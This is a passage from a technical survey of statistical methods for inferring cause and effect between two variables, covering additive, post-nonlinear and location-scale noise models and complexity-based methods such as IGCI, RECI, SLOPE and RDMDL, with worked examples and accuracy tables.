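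Mooij and colleagues found that, on the Tübingen pairs, an estimator that discards repeated values did worse than chance. Another, based on the distance to the third-nearest neighbour, returned minus infinity in both directions for most pairs, so it could not distinguish cause from effect in them. Both did well on simulated data, which have no rounding. Among the estimators that assume no particular distribution, one based on the frequency spectrum was the most robust on real data, and its performance was competitive with HSIC's.

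They also tested robustness directly by coarsening the data, spreading rounded values out again, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of one billionth. The HSIC methods kept their accuracy under all these changes. HSIC is therefore the safer choice for data with many ties.

### What the consistency theorem guarantees

A method is consistent if its probability of giving the right answer approaches 1 as the sample grows. Mooij and colleagues proved that the procedure with HSIC as its score is consistent under three conditions:

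- The joint distribution satisfies an additive noise model in one direction and not in the other.
- The kernel is bounded, non-negative and free of sudden jumps or arbitrarily steep slopes, and it can detect every kind of dependence. A Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth qualifies.
- In both directions, the average squared difference between the fitted curve and the true average curve, measured at the test points, shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

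Errors in the fitted curve create dependence between the residuals and the presumed cause, which complicates the proof and also makes thresholds hard to set. Mooij and colleagues show that replacing the true residuals with the estimated ones changes HSIC by at most a constant times the typical size of the curve's error. As that error vanishes, the forward score approaches zero while the backward score approaches a positive number.

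Many standard regression methods meet the third condition when the test data are separate, but this is harder to guarantee when the test reuses the data the curve was fitted to. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a curve that is accurate almost everywhere but has a very narrow spike at each point used to fit it. Its error on new data vanishes, yet it is wrong at every point used in a test on the old data.

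The theorem does not cover the median bandwidth or the use of p-values as scores, although both are common in practice. It also gives no minimum sample size and does not cover cases where the noise is not additive. Kpotufe and colleagues derive general conditions for consistency that cover the entropy score.

### How much noise the method can handle

The gap between the two scores depends on the amount of noise. Suppose the noise in the evenly spread example ranges from −i to i instead of −1 to 1. For i up to 1, the backward entropy score exceeds the forward one by i − log(1 + i²), and for larger i the same formula holds with i replaced by 1/i. The gap is 0.307 when i is 1, about 0.09 when i is 0.1 or 10, and about 0.01 when i is 0.01 or 100. With very little noise, X and Y nearly determine each other and both sets of residuals are tiny. When the noise is very large, X and Y are almost independent,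 and the residuals are almost independent of the input in both directions.

Kap, Aleksandrova and Engel (2021) tested this in *Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models*, using simulations that also appear in Kap's thesis. They generated data from Y = X + E and Y = X³ + E, drawing X and E from Gaussian, uniform (evenly spread) or Laplace distributions. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They varied the noise factor, the scale of the noise relative to that of the cause, over 199 values from 0.01 to 100. For each setting they simulated 100 data sets of 1000 points, fitted the curves on 800 points and compared scores on the other 200. They tried twelve scores, and the table gives the range of noise factors over which two of them reached about 90 percent accuracy. The entropy score here uses Vasicek's estimator, which is based on gaps between sorted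 values.

| Cause | Noise | Straight line, HSIC | Straight line, entropy | Cubic, HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | never | never | 0.09 to 68 |
| Gaussian | Uniform | 0.60 to 4 | 0.20 to 22 | 0.16 to 100 |
| Gaussian | Laplace | 0.38 to 2 | 0.82 to 1 | 0.11 to 70 |
| Uniform | Gaussian | 0.21 to 1 | 0.04 to 9 | 0.04 to 3 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 0.18 to 6 | 0.05 to 21 | 0.05 to 6 |
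| Uniform | Laplace | 0.15 to 1 | 0.03 to 8 | 0.05 to 3 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | 0.32 to 3 | 0.49 to 4 | 0.04 to 100 |
| Laplace | Uniform | 0.40 to 8 | 0.16 to 27 | 0.07 to 100 |
| Laplace | Laplace | 0.30 to 5 | 0.17 to 4 | 0.05 to 100 |

The entropy score reached 90 percent at every noise level for the cubic relation. It failed at every level for the linear relation with Gaussian cause and noise, as it must. For the linear relation with uniform cause and noise, the limits agreed well with the formula above. The ranges 0.18 to 6 and 0.05 to 21 are both nearly symmetric around 1 on a logarithmic scale.

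The entropy score did best overall in these simulations, but this result does not hold for rounded data. Vasicek's estimator, among others, returned minus infinity for some of the Tübingen pairs.

Kap and colleagues conclude that nonlinear relations are easier to identify than linear ones. That is probably right in general, but part of the difference in the table arises because cubing changes the size of the signal relative to the noise. Cubing a Laplace variable of scale 1 gives a standard deviation of about 27, and cubing a Gaussian one gives about 4, so noise with a factor of 10 is much smaller relative to the signal than it is for a straight line. Cubing a uniform variable reduces its standard deviation from 0.58 to 0.38, and with a uniform cause the upper limits for HSIC are nearly the same for the cubic relation as for the straight line, or slightly higher. Kap and colleagues also transformed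 the coordinates to suit the cubic relation before fitting, which gave the regression an advantage it would not have on real data.

What matters, then, is the noise relative to the variation in f(X), along with how curved f is over the range that the data cover. An experiment in Kap's thesis fits this reading. Kap moved the average of X from 0 to other values between −100 and 100 and kept the noise factor at 1. The straight-line cases were unaffected, but the method could find the direction in the cubic cases only when the average of X was 0. Around X = 10, the cubic curve has a slope of 300 and is nearly straight, so the noise is tiny by comparison and there is little curvature to help. (Kap does not give this explanation, and a poor fit may have contributed.)

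All these figures assume that one of the two directions is correct. Kap also ran HSIC with a threshold of 0.05 for the p-value, counting a result as correct only if the test accepted the true direction and rejected the reverse. The range for uniform cause and noise shrank from 0.18–6 to 0.38–3. With a straight line and a Gaussian cause, no level of noise gave 90 percent accuracy unless Kap used all 1000 points for both fitting and testing.

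## Assumptions to use when the noise is not simply added

If the additive noise test rejects both directions, a plot of the residuals often shows why. In an invented example, households with an income of 30,000 euros spend an average of 1,000 euros a year on holidays, and nine in ten spend between 200 and 2,000. Households with an income of 90,000 euros spend 3,000 on average, and nine in ten spend between 600 and 6,000. The residuals spread out more as income rises, so no additive noise model fits from income to spending. The reverse model will usually fail too, because incomes vary more among households that spend a lot on holidays than among those that spend little.

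Residuals can also become skewed at one end of the plot. If exam marks are capped at 100, the marks of students who studied for many hours bunch just below the limit, with a few far below it, while the marks of students who studied less scatter evenly around their average. Additive noise can have any shape, including a skewed one, but the shape must be the same at every value of the cause, and here it changes with the hours studied.

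When the noise is not simply added, forcing the additive noise test to choose a direction can be worse than tossing a coin. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on simulated pairs. The additive noise test was right for only 6 of 100 pairs in which the spread of the noise changed with the cause, and for 2 of 100 in which the noise was multiplied by a function of the cause. The residuals usually depended more strongly on the input in the true direction than in the reverse, so the test chose the reverse.

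If tests reject the additive noise model in both directions, a different noise model may help, but only if the assumption of additive noise caused the rejection. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* notes that rejection in both directions can also indicate a confounder.

### A distortion applied after the noise

The post-nonlinear model keeps the additive noise but passes the sum through a second function:

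Y = h(f(X) + E), with E independent of X.

The outer function h must be invertible, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Zhang and Hyvärinen interpret it as distortion by a sensor or a measurement. In the exam example, f(X) + E would be what a student knows after X hours of study, and h would convert that knowledge into a mark that levels off towards 100.

The model also covers multiplicative noise. If each household's spending is a fixed share of its income multiplied by a household-specific factor, the logarithm of spending is the logarithm of income plus noise, and h is the exponential function. Someone who suspects this can take logarithms and run the ordinary additive test. The post-nonlinear method is for cases where the right transformation is unknown and must be estimated from the data.

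To recover the noise, one has to undo the distortion and subtract the effect of the cause, since E = h⁻¹(Y) − f(X). Zhang and Hyvärinen train two neural networks, a(Y) and b(X), so that the difference Ê = a(Y) − b(X) has as little mutual information with X as possible. This amounts to maximising the average of

log p(Ê) + log |a′(Y)|.

The first term is large when the residuals lie close together. The second term cancels any gain the fit would get from just shrinking the scale of Y. The next step is to test whether Ê is independent of X, then repeat the procedure with X and Y swapped. The method found the right direction for every data set in an early competition, though there were only eight.

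Fitting this model is harder than fitting a regression curve, because the residuals can become independent of X even when the direction is wrong. *Rank-Based Causal Discovery for Post-Nonlinear Models* (Keropyan, Strieder and Drton, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. Both networks may produce constants. Requiring a to be invertible rules this out, but a flexible b may still match a(Y) at every data point. In both cases all the residuals are equal, so a wrong direction passes the test, as it does with an overfitted regression curve.

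Their remedy is to estimate f without measuring dependence. An increasing h changes the values of Y but not their order, so f can be estimated from the ranks of Y alone. For example, if f is a straight line with slope β and E is Gaussian with variance 1, the probability that point j has a higher Y than point i is Φ(β(xⱼ − xᵢ)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. One chooses the β that makes the observed order most probable, then estimates h, and finally tests for independence.

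An inaccurate estimate of h can also cause the opposite error. In an example from *Enabling Causal Discovery in Post-Nonlinear Models with Normalizing Flows* (2024), an earlier neural method estimated the inverse badly, so its residuals still depended on the true cause. The paper instead uses a network that is invertible by construction.

A post-nonlinear model also cannot describe a cause that changes the spread of its effect but not the average, no matter how the model is fitted. For example, darts thrown from further away may scatter more widely around the same average point. In the model, X affects Y only through f(X), so two distances that give the same average must also give the same spread.

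### Spread that changes with the cause

The location-scale noise model gives the spread a function of its own:

Y = f(X) + s(X)E, with E independent of X and s(X) always positive.

This model reduces to the additive noise model if s is constant. It lets the spread rise, fall or do both as X increases, whatever the average does, but the noise must keep the same basic shape. It therefore suits the darts and the holiday spending but not the exam marks.

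Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model*, and Immer and colleagues independently worked out when such a model also fits in reverse. Let q(y) be the logarithm of the density of Y, and r(x, y) the logarithm of the density of X given Y. A backward model can exist only if

q″ + (s′/G)q′ + ∂²r/∂y² + (s/G)∂²r/∂x∂y + (s′/G)∂r/∂y = 0,

where G = sf′ + s′(y − f), at every x and y for which G is not zero. The linear Gaussian example from the first section, Y = X + E, satisfies it. There s and G are 1 and s′ is 0, and the three remaining terms are −0.5, −0.5 and 1.

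At a single value of x, the equation determines q from r, f and s except for two numbers. The same q must also satisfy the equation at every other value of x. A backward model therefore requires an unlikely match between the distribution of Y and the mechanism, much as in the additive case. Immer and colleagues knew of no complete list of the exceptions like the one for post-nonlinear models. Their theorem also applies only to variables without upper or lower limits, which excludes many real quantities.

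There are two ways to choose a direction. One compares likelihoods, which measure how probable the data are under the fitted model for each direction. The other calculates standardised residuals,

(Y − estimated average at X) / (estimated spread at X),

and tests them for independence of X, as in the additive procedure. Three methods differ in how they estimate the two curves and which comparison they make:

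- **LOCI**, by Immer and colleagues, treats the noise as Gaussian and fits the average and the spread together, with either smooth curves or a neural network. One version compares likelihoods and the other applies HSIC to the standardised residuals.
- **GRCI**, by Strobl and Lasko, uses one regression for the average and another for the average size of the deviations. It then compares the mutual information between the residuals and the supposed cause. It allows noise of any shape.
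- **HECI**, from Xu, Mian and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Presence of Heteroscedastic Noise*, divides the range of the supposed cause into bins and treats the noise as constant within each. As Xu and colleagues explain, it assumes Gaussian noise and uses a score that penalises extra bins. They proved that the direction is identifiable for linear relations with changing spread and for nonlinear relations with constant spread, but for the combination they have only experiments.

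Immer and colleagues report the following accuracies, in percent, for 100 simulated pairs of each kind. The first three columns use S-shaped curves. The last uses a collection by Mooij and colleagues, whose random smooth functions need not follow any of these models. The LOCI figures are for the neural network.

| Method | Additive noise | Location-scale noise | Multiplied uniform noise | Random functions |
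|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise test | 100 | 6 | 2 | 77 |
| LOCI, likelihood | 100 | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| LOCI, independence | 100 | 89 | 100 | 79 |
| GRCI | 94 | 87 | 88 | 77 |
| HECI | 55 | 55 | 33 | 49 |

The likelihood version of LOCI made no mistakes in the first three columns but was no better than chance in the last.

### How the likelihood can mislead

In *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models*, Sun and Schulte (2023) studied why the likelihood fails. They generated data sets of 10,000 points from a location-scale model and compared LOCI with a similar method called CAREFL. Both assumed Gaussian noise. When the noise was Gaussian, the likelihood versions of both methods were right every time, however strong the noise. When the noise was uniform, their accuracy was 60 to 70 percent at low and moderate noise levels and 10 percent at high ones. The independence versions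 were right every time except at the lowest noise level, where they scored 70 and 90 percent.

The likelihood favours the direction with the more precise predictions. In the worst case, with both variables rescaled to variance 1, the average variance of the effect Y at a given X was 0.994, while that of the cause X at a given Y was 0.677, so the cause was easier to predict. The true model still has the higher likelihood if the noise distribution is right, because it then describes the data exactly, but it can lose that advantage if the distribution is wrong. Sun and Schulte found that the cause had the smaller average variance given the other variable in about 40 percent of the Tübingen pairs.

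More data does not fix a wrong assumption about the noise distribution either. The likelihood version of CAREFL was tested in 336 simulated settings where the assumed distribution was wrong. It was right less than half the time in 86 percent of them, and its accuracy often fell as the sample grew. Most of these simulations had misleading variances, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often a user would meet the problem. A wrong noise distribution does not always cause failure by itself, since LOCI scored perfectly with multiplied uniform noise.

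The independence test is more robust because it does not need to know the noise distribution. Under the model, the average of Y at X is f(X) + s(X)·mean(E), and its standard deviation is s(X)·SD(E). The standardised residual is therefore

(Y − average) / standard deviation = (E − mean(E)) / SD(E).

All terms involving X cancel. This holds for noise of any shape with finite variance, if the estimates of the average and spread are accurate, which requires enough data. With the right noise distribution and 500 points, the likelihood version of CAREFL did better than the independence version in 49 of 84 settings. With 5000 points, the two versions performed nearly equally well.

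Another remedy is to keep the likelihood but allow more shapes of noise. *Skewness-Robust Causal Discovery in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2025) does this for skewed noise with a method called SKEWD. In later tests, the likelihood version of SKEWD found the correct direction for every pair in three simulated collections with skewed location-scale noise, but for only 54 percent of the pairs with random functions.

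### Quantiles in place of a noise distribution

A quantile is the value below which a given fraction of a distribution lies. For example, 90 percent of households with an income of 30,000 euros spend less than the 0.9 quantile of spending at that income. Estimating several quantiles of Y at each value of X shows how Y is spread without assuming a formula for the noise.

Tagasovska, Vatter and Chavez-Demoulin (2018), in *Nonparametric Quantile-Based Causal Discovery*, base a method called QCCD on this idea. For the 0.9 quantile, QCCD penalizes an estimate by 0.9 for each unit it is too low and by 0.1 for each unit it is too high, so the true quantile has the lowest expected penalty. For the direction from X to Y, QCCD adds the penalty for estimating X on its own to the penalty for estimating Y given X. It does the same in reverse, averages over many quantiles and chooses the direction with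 the lower total. The total is a proxy for the description length, the number of bits needed to write down the data.

QCCD does not test residuals, and no theorem establishes which mechanisms make the direction identifiable for it. On the simulated pairs of Immer and colleagues, its accuracy was 82 percent for additive noise, 96 for location-scale noise and 99 for multiplied noise, but only 62 for random functions. On location-scale pairs, its accuracy fell from 95.5 percent with mildly skewed noise to 21.5 with strongly skewed noise and 11 with extremely skewed noise.

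Those figures for skewed noise come from *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (October 2026), which introduces LOSCAR. This method uses quantiles to calculate standardised residuals, then tests them for independence. Under a location-scale model, the distance between any two quantiles of Y at a given X is s(X) times a constant. LOSCAR therefore divides each ordinary residual by the distance between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. In the holiday example, this distance is 1,800 euros at the lower income and 5,400 at the higher one. A low-income household that spends 1,900 euros has an ordinary residual of 900, and a high-income household that spends 5,700 has one of 2,700, but both have a standardised residual of 0.5.

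The averages and quantiles come from TabPFN, a neural network already trained on many prediction tasks with tables. It takes a new data set as input and predicts from it without further training, which is what "in-context" means in the title. LOSCAR runs the network in both directions, applies HSIC and chooses the direction with the higher p-value.

On the same three skewed collections, LOSCAR scored 96.5, 97.5 and 93 percent. It averaged 90.0 percent over 19 collections of pairs, most of them simulated. The closest competitor, which assumes heavy-tailed noise, averaged 89.5 percent, so the lead is negligible. The independence version of LOCI averaged 84.5 percent and QCCD 67.6 percent.

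Much of LOSCAR's success depends on the regression method. A version that used spline curves instead of TabPFN averaged 75.0 percent, and on location-scale pairs with S-shaped curves it scored 38 percent, compared with 99 percent for the original. A newer release of TabPFN also did worse, apparently because its curves were less smooth.

### What a wider class costs

These models differ in how fast each quantile of Y moves as X increases. At a given X, all the quantiles move at the same speed if the noise is additive, while with location-scale noise the speed is a linear function of Y. With post-nonlinear noise, the speed is a fixed function of Y multiplied by a factor that depends on X. *Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (2025) proposes a more general assumption. As Daniušis (2026) explains in *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference*, the speed may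 be any weighted sum of a few functions of Y chosen in advance, so the assumption covers the additive and location-scale models.

Each extension can describe more causal mechanisms, but it can also describe more of the patterns that appear in the wrong direction. Recall the example Y = X + E, with X and E spread evenly between −1 and 1. The additive model identifies the direction because the range of X narrows as Y moves away from zero. But X is spread evenly over that range at every Y, so

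X = 0.5Y + (1 − 0.5|Y|)E′,

where E′ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and is independent of Y. This is a location-scale model, and it fits the wrong direction perfectly. *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery* (2022) gives an example of the same kind, and points out that it does not contradict the identifiability theorem, which excludes variables with limits. The paper adds that the backward model of additive data typically has a changing spread, so allowing for one tends to help the wrong direction.

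The causal direction in the holiday example can also be undecidable. Suppose the logarithms of income and of the household's own factor are both Gaussian with the same variance. The logarithms then follow the linear Gaussian model, which is reversible, so X can be written as √Y × M, with M independent of Y. No additive model fits in either direction, while location-scale and post-nonlinear models fit in both.

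How much accuracy does the extra flexibility cost in practice? The LOSCAR paper allows a fairly clean comparison, because it also ran the additive test with TabPFN as the regression method. Accuracies are in percent:

| Simulated pairs | Additive test | LOSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 |
| Additive, strongly skewed noise | 100 | 98 |
| Random functions, low noise | 74 | 72 |
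| Random functions, ordinary noise | 75 | 79 |
| Polynomials with various kinds of noise | 38 | 86 |
| Location-scale noise | 12 | 99 |
| Multiplied uniform noise | 0 | 100 |

Allowing the spread to change never lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points on any of the 19 collections, and it sometimes raised accuracy by a very large amount. The exact examples prove that asymmetry can be lost, but in these data that mattered far less than using a model that was too narrow.

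A practical rule is to start with the additive model and keep its answer if it fits in exactly one direction. If it fits in neither direction and the residuals fan out, the next step is a location-scale model, with the direction chosen by testing whether the residuals are independent of the input rather than by comparing likelihoods, unless there is good reason to trust a particular noise distribution. If the residuals change shape near a limit of the scale, a transformation or a post-nonlinear model is more suitable. If a model fits in both directions, a wider class that contains it will not help, because that class will also fit in both directions.

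## Choosing the direction with the simpler or more regular description

If the effect is a noise-free, invertible function of the cause, testing residuals cannot distinguish the two directions, because the residuals are zero in both. Another family of methods can still give an answer by comparing the two directions as descriptions of the same data and choosing the simpler or more regular one.

### Why the causal order should be shorter to describe

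A joint distribution can be described in either order. For the weather stations, one can give the distribution of altitudes and then how temperature depends on altitude, or the distribution of temperatures and then which altitudes occur at each temperature. In the first description, geology and the people who chose the sites determined the altitudes, while physics determines how air cools with height, so knowing one part does not help in guessing the other. In the second, the distribution of temperatures results from both the altitudes and the cooling, so it contains information about how temperature depends on altitude.

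Independence of cause and mechanism is the assumption that a cause's distribution and the mechanism carry no information about each other. It does not mean that X and Y are statistically independent, since they are dependent throughout. The T-shirt argument for additive noise models relied on this assumption too.

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, made the idea exact with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. If X causes Y, then up to a constant,

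K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)).

The right-hand side is the length of one particular description of the joint distribution, so it cannot be less than the length of the shortest description. The left-hand side equals that shortest length, because its two parts share no information, so describing them together is no shorter than describing them separately.

Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate this with a variable that takes two values and shifts a bell curve. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a heater is on, and the room temperature has a mean of 22 degrees with the heater on and 16 with it off, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. Describing the heater first takes a fair coin and three numbers: 16, 22 and 2. Describing the temperature first takes the same three numbers for a distribution with two humps, and then a rule for the heater:

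P(on | temperature y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(y − 19))).

This rule contains two more numbers, 1.5 and 19, but both follow from the first three. Describing the two parts separately in this order therefore repeats some of the information.

No program can compute K for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Janzing and Schölkopf compare this to statistical independence, which no finite sample can settle either, so researchers use tests that rest on further assumptions.

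These methods replace Kolmogorov complexity (K) in two ways. IGCI and RECI take "no information" to mean that a specific correlation should be zero. SLOPE and RDMDL use the minimum description length principle, which measures description length in bits using a fixed list of models instead of all possible programs.

### IGCI and the slope of a noise-free curve

Information Geometric Causal Inference, or IGCI, applies to Y = f(X) without noise, where f is invertible. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, start with both variables scaled to run from 0 to 1 and an f that always rises. Take Y = X² and five evenly spaced values of X:

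| X | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 1 |

Three of the five values of Y lie in the lowest quarter of the range because the curve is flat there and maps a wide range of X to a narrow range of Y. The inverse curve, X = √Y, is therefore steepest where the Y values are most crowded. If Y were the cause, this match between its distribution and the mechanism would be a coincidence.

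The score measures the match with the logarithm of the slope. With the points sorted by X, it is

C(X → Y) = average of log( |yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ| / |xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ| ).

In the example, the slopes between neighbours are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and the average of their logarithms is −0.22. Swapping the variables turns each slope into its reciprocal, so the backward score is 0.22. IGCI chooses the direction with the negative score, which here is X → Y.

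In general, if the density of X is uncorrelated with log f′, the average of log f′ over the data equals its plain average over the interval from 0 to 1. The curve rises by 1 over that interval, so its average slope is 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the score is at most log 1 = 0. It is zero only for a straight line, in which case IGCI cannot tell cause from effect.

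The score also equals the entropy of Y minus the entropy of X, so IGCI amounts to choosing the variable with the less even distribution as the effect. A version that estimates the entropies directly does not use how the values of X and Y are paired.

Janzing, Steudel and colleagues (2014) argue in *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* that crowding on steep stretches is suspicious, and crowding on flat ones is not, because steep stretches are necessarily rare. With an average slope of 1, at most a tenth of the interval can have a slope of 10 or more, whereas nearly all of it can be flatter than average. They prove that if n values of the cause are drawn uniformly from the interval, the probability that their log slopes add up to c or more is at most e^(−c). For 100 points from Y = X², the sum for the backward direction, from Y to X, is typically about 31. If Y were the cause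 and its values were drawn uniformly, a sum that large would have a probability below one in ten trillion.

They also show that, on a grid, the IGCI score compares how many rising functions pass through the observed points in each direction. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) derives IGCI another way, as the noise-free limit of a rule that treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them.

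### The choice of a reference distribution

Assuming that values are drawn evenly is a substantial assumption. IGCI measures irregularity as distance from a reference distribution, and so far the reference has been uniform. A uniform reference makes little sense for a quantity without natural limits, since a single outlier can change its range. The usual alternative is a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the variable. The user scales both variables to run from 0 to 1 for the uniform reference, or to variance 1 for the Gaussian, and then applies the same formula.

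IGCI can give opposite answers with the uniform and Gaussian references. Suppose X is a percentile rank, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and Y is that rank converted to a value on a bell curve cut off three standard deviations either side of the mean. With the uniform reference, IGCI's score is −0.39, which points to X as the cause. With the Gaussian reference, the score is 0.17, which points to Y. In each case, IGCI selects the variable whose distribution is closer to the reference.

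Daniušis and colleagues found such disagreements surprisingly rare in their experiments. Their simulations show another weakness, however. They drew 1000 values of X from one of several distributions, applied a noise-free function, and repeated this 100 times. The percentages of correct answers with the uniform reference were:

| Values of the cause | Square and cube roots | Squares and cubes | Random curves with several steep steps |
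|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Concentrated near 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Concentrated near 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Concentrated near 1 | 100 | 0 | 85 |

Root functions are steep near 0, and power functions are steep near 1. If the values of the cause happen to lie in the steep part of the curve, the inferred direction is wrong every time, however large the sample. An irregular curve is safer because the peaks of the cause's distribution are unlikely to coincide with all of the curve's steep steps. The independence assumption is therefore more reliable for complicated mechanisms than for simple textbook curves.

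Noise creates a further problem by making the slope score rise without limit in both directions as the sample grows. This happens because neighbouring values of X move closer together while their values of Y still differ by the noise. The user then has to calculate both scores and choose the lower. Daniušis and colleagues proved that the entropy rule tolerates a small amount of noise, and they tried IGCI on noisy water levels from 22 places along the Rhine, where upstream levels influence downstream ones. IGCI was right for 189 of 231 pairs of places with the uniform reference and 193 with the Gaussian. These results are impressive, but the pairs all come from the same 22 series on one river, so they are far from independent tests.

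### RECI and the size of the prediction error

Regression Error based Causal Inference (RECI) is even simpler. In *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors*, Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues (2019) scale both variables to run from 0 to 1 and fit a curve in each direction, as in the additive noise test. They then compare only the mean squared errors and take the variable predicted with the smaller error as the effect.

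A scatterplot with little noise looks like a thick line. If the line has vertical width w at some point, its horizontal width there is w divided by the slope. Suppose the values of the cause are evenly spread, the noise level is constant, and the slope is 1/2 over the first half of the cause's range and 3/2 over the second. The horizontal width is then 2w in the first half and 2w/3 in the second. The average of the squared widths is 2.2 times w², so predicting the cause from the effect gives 2.2 times the squared error of predicting the effect from the cause.

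Blöbaum and colleagues prove that the error is never smaller for the cause, in the limit of vanishing noise, under these conditions:

- The average effect at each value of the cause follows a smooth curve that always rises, from 0 to 1, and whose inverse has a bounded slope.
- The cause and the noise both have limited ranges.
- Across the range of the cause, the slope of the curve is uncorrelated with the density of the cause multiplied by the variance of the noise.

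The two errors are equal only for a straight line. Unlike the additive noise model, RECI allows the noise to depend on the cause. But the theorem gives no threshold for how small the noise must be. Blöbaum and colleagues also admit that the last condition is not obvious. They defend it by treating the curve as a law of nature that stays the same while background conditions change the cause and the noise. The condition could fail where somebody designed the mechanism to suit the cause, or where the two adapted to each other over a long time.

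Their simulations broadly agree with the theory. On the collections by Mooij and colleagues, RECI did best where the noise was low, although the additive noise test was better overall. When they made the noise depend strongly on the cause and used non-invertible functions, RECI still worked and the additive noise test did worse than guessing.

RECI's result depends on the type of curve the user fits. Suppose Y = X² exactly, with X spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the user fits curves of the form a + bx² in both directions. The forward error is zero. The backward curve cannot match a square root and leaves a quarter of the variance of X unexplained, so RECI easily picks the right direction. A regressor flexible enough to fit both shapes has no error in either direction, so the difference between the errors disappears. With noisy data, overfitting has the same effect if the user measures the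 errors on the points used for fitting.

Blöbaum and colleagues, who measured errors on separate data, also found that simple curves generally worked better than flexible ones. They suggest that the average effect given the cause may follow a simpler curve than the average cause given the effect, which would make a simple regressor lose more accuracy in the wrong direction. They call this speculative, and it fails if the true relation is Y = √X, because the simple curve then fits perfectly backwards and RECI gets the direction wrong. Using a simple regressor therefore adds an assumption about which shapes real mechanisms have. Daniušis compared two versions of RECI on twelve mostly simulated collections. The version that fitted only a constant and a cubic term averaged 43 percent, while the version that fitted polynomials of up to degree nine averaged 61 percent.

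### Counting bits with SLOPE

Description-length methods charge for the complexity of the curve directly. Marx and Vreeken (2017), in *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression*, introduced SLOPE, which adds up the bits needed to write down X and then Y given X, does the same in reverse, and chooses the shorter total. For the direction from X to Y it counts:

- **The values of X.** Each costs log₂(1/τ) bits, where τ is the smallest gap between two different values. A thousand values recorded in steps of 0.01 cost about 6,600 bits, whatever their distribution.
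- **The curve.** SLOPE chooses from linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential and reciprocal functions, and pays for the choice and for each parameter to about three digits.
- **The errors.** It encodes them as Gaussian noise, at ½ log₂(2πeσ²) + log₂(1/τ) bits per point, where σ is their standard deviation and τ is now the resolution of Y.

Each parameter adds roughly 25 bits to the description, and halving σ saves one bit per point. With 1000 points, an additional parameter therefore shortens the description if it reduces σ by at least about 2 percent. Counting the parameters' bits protects against needlessly complicated curves without a separate rule for overfitting.

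SLOPE can also use local curves. Where one value of X occurs with many values of Y, it sorts those values, assigns them evenly spaced positions along an interval and tries to fit a curve to them. For instance, if the Y values at each X are themselves about equally spaced, a short formula can replace a long list of errors. SLOPE keeps a local curve only if it shortens the total description, and all local curves must be of the same type. In simulations with 1000 points, it began to use local curves consistently only when X had 40 or fewer distinct values.

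SLOPE's total description length is meant to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, but the description of the cause has almost no effect on the decision. The resolutions of X and Y each enter the total once in both directions, so they cancel when the two totals are compared. The decision then depends on the size of the errors and the length of the curve's description, which makes SLOPE similar to RECI with a penalty for complexity.

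### Putting the cause back into the count with RDMDL

Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, object that SLOPE and several similar methods, including the quantile method of Tagasovska and colleagues, encode the cause as if it had a uniform, Gaussian or other preset distribution. If cause and mechanism are independent, the effect's own distribution should contain traces of the mechanism, so the difference between the two variables' own code lengths should be informative. When Brogueira and Figueiredo judged real pairs by this difference alone, four of these methods did little or no better than chance.

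Their method, RDMDL, appeared in April 2026. It asks how many bits per value one needs to reproduce X with an average squared error of D. An exact copy of a continuous variable would take infinitely many bits, and most of them would record accidents of the sample. RDMDL therefore takes the tolerance from a standard rule for histograms. By the Freedman–Diaconis rule, the bin width δ is twice the range of the middle half of the data, divided by the cube root of the number of points, and D is δ²/12. The cost per value is then

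(d / 2) × log₂(1/D),

where d is the information dimension. To estimate d, RDMDL sorts the data into finer and finer bins and measures how fast the entropy of the histogram grows. In theory d is 1 for a smooth continuous variable and 0 for one with separate values. For 1000 values spread evenly from 0 to 1, δ is 0.1 and each value costs about 5.1 bits. A variable that takes only a few distinct values costs almost nothing. (The formula leaves out smaller terms that depend on the shape of the distribution, which is justified only when D is very small.)

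RDMDL counts the bits for the mechanism in a more conventional way. It fits a single curve, which may be a polynomial of degree up to five or a reciprocal, exponential or logarithmic function, and encodes the errors as Gaussian. Each parameter takes half the base-2 logarithm of the number of points, or about 5 bits for 1000 points.

On the real pairs, both parts of the count were informative, but they did not reinforce each other as the theory predicts. When the two disagreed, the correct one should usually have been stronger, but it was not. RDMDL's results may therefore come more from combining two useful cues than from approximating Kolmogorov complexity.

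### Graph Dirichlet energy, a score without a fitted curve

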